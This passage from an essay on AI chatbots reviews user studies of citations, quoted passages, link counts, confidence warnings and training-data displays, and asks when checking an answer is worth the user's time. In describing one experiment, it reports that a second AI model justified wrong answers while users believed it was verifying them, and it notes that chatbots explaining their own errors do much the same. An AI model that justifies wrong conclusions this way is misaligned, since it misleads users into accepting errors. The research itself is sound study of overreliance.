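The closest follow-up from 2026, *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, describes citations for data analysis that open a floating window showing the steps and results behind a claim about a dataset. In one online experiment, participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In another, participants rated incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with either no explanation or the code behind the analysis. Ratings moved in the right direction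 for both kinds of claim, but participants were rating accuracy, not deciding whether to accept a claim.

### Explanations that can be checked

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* offers a reason why explanations of AI advice have rarely led people to rely on it appropriately. They argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Even an accurate description of how the system reached its answer doesn't do this. They add that many tasks offer no easy way to verify an answer, whatever the explanation.

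One of Theta's wrong answers came with an explanation that readers could check without opening a page. Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave its population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. Comparing the two numbers shows that Brazil has about half the continent's people, not two-thirds, so the explanation contradicts the answer.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Because the researchers hadn't varied the contradictions deliberately and only three questions had them, something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. Still, several participants gave the numbers for Brazil as their reason for disagreeing.

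The data-analysis experiments fit the same argument. Code fully records how a system reached a result, but most people can't check a claim by reading code. The floating window showed the steps and results in a form they could follow, and the researchers suggest this is why it exposed more of the wrong claims.

In Fok and Weld's view, whether a source makes an answer easier to check matters more to a user than whether it influenced the answer. That seems right for a single factual answer, but not for deciding how much to trust the system's future answers.

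### When checking is worth the time

Even when people can check an answer, it may not be worth their time. A simple formula gives the average amount of time a check saves:

time saved = (chance the answer is wrong) × (share of errors the check catches) × (time an error would cost) − (time the check takes)

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, each wrong answer wastes 20 minutes of the user's time, and a check catches every error. Checking an answer then saves an average of 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes, minus the time the check takes. A three-minute check therefore loses a minute on average, while a 30-second check saves a minute and a half.

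A user who skips the three-minute check will sometimes accept a wrong answer, which an experimenter would record as overreliance. But checking every answer would take that user more time than the errors waste. For checking to be worth the time, a designer has to make it faster, help it catch more errors, or direct it to the answers most likely to be wrong.

Checking an answer is worth more time when an error would do more harm. If a wrong answer would waste ten hours, a perfect check saves an hour on average, so even a long check is worthwhile. Lost time is a poor measure of the harm from a dangerous dose of medicine. People seem to take the stakes into account, since 39% of those in Warren and colleagues' survey gave important or high-stakes subjects as a reason for checking.

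Real checks also miss errors. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who clicked spent about a minute longer on the question (2.11 minutes against 1.08). When Theta was wrong, they got the right answer 13 percentage points more often than people who had links but didn't click. If clicking caused the whole difference, a click in the example above would avoid 13% of errors and save about 15 seconds, much less than the minute it takes. Clicking may also have stopped some people from rejecting right answers, making it more valuable. But for everyday questions, a low click rate may be reasonable.

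### Quoted passages

Showing the relevant passage beside the answer is the most obvious way to speed up checking. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred excerpts to bare links because excerpts showed which part of a page the chatbot was using and took less effort to check. One interviewee admitted that they probably skip the sources when in a rush.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether source passages help people spot errors. They gave 162 people 15 short answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group of 54 had the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, according to the keyword-search formula BM25. A third saw another AI model's explanation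 of the answer.

The next table shows the average time per correct judgment, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, and the share of right answers they rejected. The shares are calculated from each group's overall accuracy and acceptance rate, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The last column applies the earlier example, in which 10% of answers are wrong and each error wastes 20 minutes.

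| What people saw | Time per judgment | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Average time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 26% | 9% | 43 seconds |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 19% | 16% | 64 seconds |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 60% | 2% | 23 seconds |

The passages worked best in this example. They were faster to use than the full article, and people who saw them accepted no more errors. But those people also rejected more correct answers, perhaps because three paragraphs sometimes left out the supporting detail. This would cancel the extra time saved only if each wrongly rejected answer wasted about six minutes or more.

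The AI explanation was the fastest to use, but people who saw it missed more than half of the errors. They also trusted the system that had produced the answers more than the other groups did. The missed errors had little effect on their overall accuracy because they rejected very few right answers. Accuracy was 86% with the full article, 83% with passages and 81% with explanations, and the differences were not statistically significant.

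The test put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers had asked the second model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Participants, however, believed that it was checking the answers and might disagree, and it sometimes did, despite its instructions. A model that actually checked the answers would probably mislead people less often. But a chatbot that explains its own wrong answer is doing much the same thing as the second model, because it is justifying a conclusion it has already given.

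Passages worked less well when the answer combined several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to an animal. The full article gave the highest accuracy on these answers, although its lead over the passages wasn't statistically significant. This is a reason to show a passage and link the full page as well. The articles were fairly short and written for the general public. With a long legal judgment, a passage would save much more time, but it could more easily leave out an exception that changes the meaning.

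All these results come from people who looked at the evidence, because Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants hadn't opened the supporting information and replaced participants who repeatedly failed to open it. The experiment shows how well people check with each kind of display, but not whether a visible passage would lead the many users who never click links to start checking.

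### The number of links

Five links give a reader more evidence than one, but they can make a claim slower to check. Suppose only one of five cited pages contains the claim. A reader who opens them in random order will read three on average to find it. At a minute per page, the check takes three minutes, compared with one minute for a single link to the right page. Three minutes is more than the check is worth in the example above.

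Ding and colleagues' experiment is the only one described here that varied the number of citations. People trusted answers with one citation about as much as answers with five. However, 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations checked at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. Longer lists may encourage checking. But a brief hover counted as a check, so people who saw five citations may only have been more likely to pass the mouse over one by accident.

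The experiment didn't measure whether people with fewer links found more errors, so it doesn't show which design is better. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed also disagreed, with some thinking one credible source was enough and another suggesting "at least 10 good sources". Placing each link beside the statement it supports might satisfy both groups, because a reader could check one claim without going through the whole list. Łajewska and Balog's results slightly favor this arrangement, but the difference between 27 and 23 switches is too small to be firm evidence.

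### Highlighting and warnings

A display can save users time by showing them which answers to check, even if each check takes just as long. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and each uncaught error wastes 20 minutes. A three-minute check that always catches errors would save an average of only two minutes per answer, so it isn't worthwhile. Now suppose the chatbot puts a warning on 20 answers, including five of the wrong ones. A quarter of the marked answers are wrong, so checking one saves five minutes on average, which is more than the check takes. Only one in 16 unmarked answers is wrong, so checking one saves an average of just 75 seconds.

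The value of a warning depends on its accuracy. Warren and colleagues showed some people a sign of low confidence in an answer, such as a label, a figure of 30% or a sentence advising them to double-check, and showed others a sign of high confidence. They assigned the signs without regard to whether the answer was right. People rated the accuracy of answers marked low-confidence at 3.62 out of 5 and those marked high-confidence at 3.77, and the effect was not significantly different for right and wrong answers. People evidently believed the signs to some extent, whether or not the signs were correct, so a warning on a correct answer would make people doubt good information.

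The screenshots also gave people no chance to act on the warning, so the experiment can show that the warning slightly lowered their opinion of an answer, but not that it led them to look for evidence. A warning that makes people check an answer is much more useful than one that makes them reject it, because 15 of the 20 marked answers in the example are right.

Highlighting particular phrases can narrow the search further. Warren and colleagues describe two earlier experiments. In one, highlighting parts of an answer according to their factuality made the answer easier to validate and increased people's trust. In the other, highlighting the uncertain parts reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers.

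A sign of high confidence may discourage users from checking an answer. One interviewee took it to mean that the chatbot had already verified the answer, so there was no need to check. Others interpreted a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, the share of it that was accurate, or how closely it followed its source. An answer could follow its source perfectly and still be wrong, so a reader who confuses these meanings might skip a necessary check. A short label such as "the linked page contains this figure" would be harder to misread than "85% confident".

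### Displays of training data

All the experiments described so far tested links, retrieved text or explanations. Very little evidence exists on how people respond to seeing training data. AI-tribution, a 2026 experiment on generated music with 26 participants, is one of the few tests. The researchers staged the matches between the music and its supposed sources, and measured attitudes and engagement.

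That makes the experiment useful for learning whether listeners want this information and how they respond to it. It can't show whether a real attribution method would find the right songs. It also provides no evidence about reliance on factual answers, because a piece of music isn't right or wrong in the way a date or a dose is.

For text, no published experiment seems to have tested whether a display like OLMoTrace helps people judge factual accuracy. Results for web links may not apply to such displays, because people might take a highlight as confirmation of a false statement that many websites repeat.

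Visual displays can mislead even people who know the technology well. *VArify* (2026), a paper on a tool for checking AI answers in food science, describes an earlier finding that experts in knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) could trust wrong answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking visualizations.

Checking an answer against a training-data display is also slow, because many of the documents OLMoTrace lists are off topic and many of the passages TrackStar ranks highly don't state the fact in question. A user might read the whole list and learn something true about the model, but still be unable to tell whether the answer was right.

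A proper test would show people a mixture of right and wrong answers from an open model. Some people would see the real highlights, some would see highlights and documents taken from other answers, and some would see neither. If the real display helped, people would reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. If the substituted highlights raised trust as much as the real ones, people would be responding to the look of the display rather than its evidence. Ai2 is well placed to run this experiment because it already has a public chat site and a working tool.
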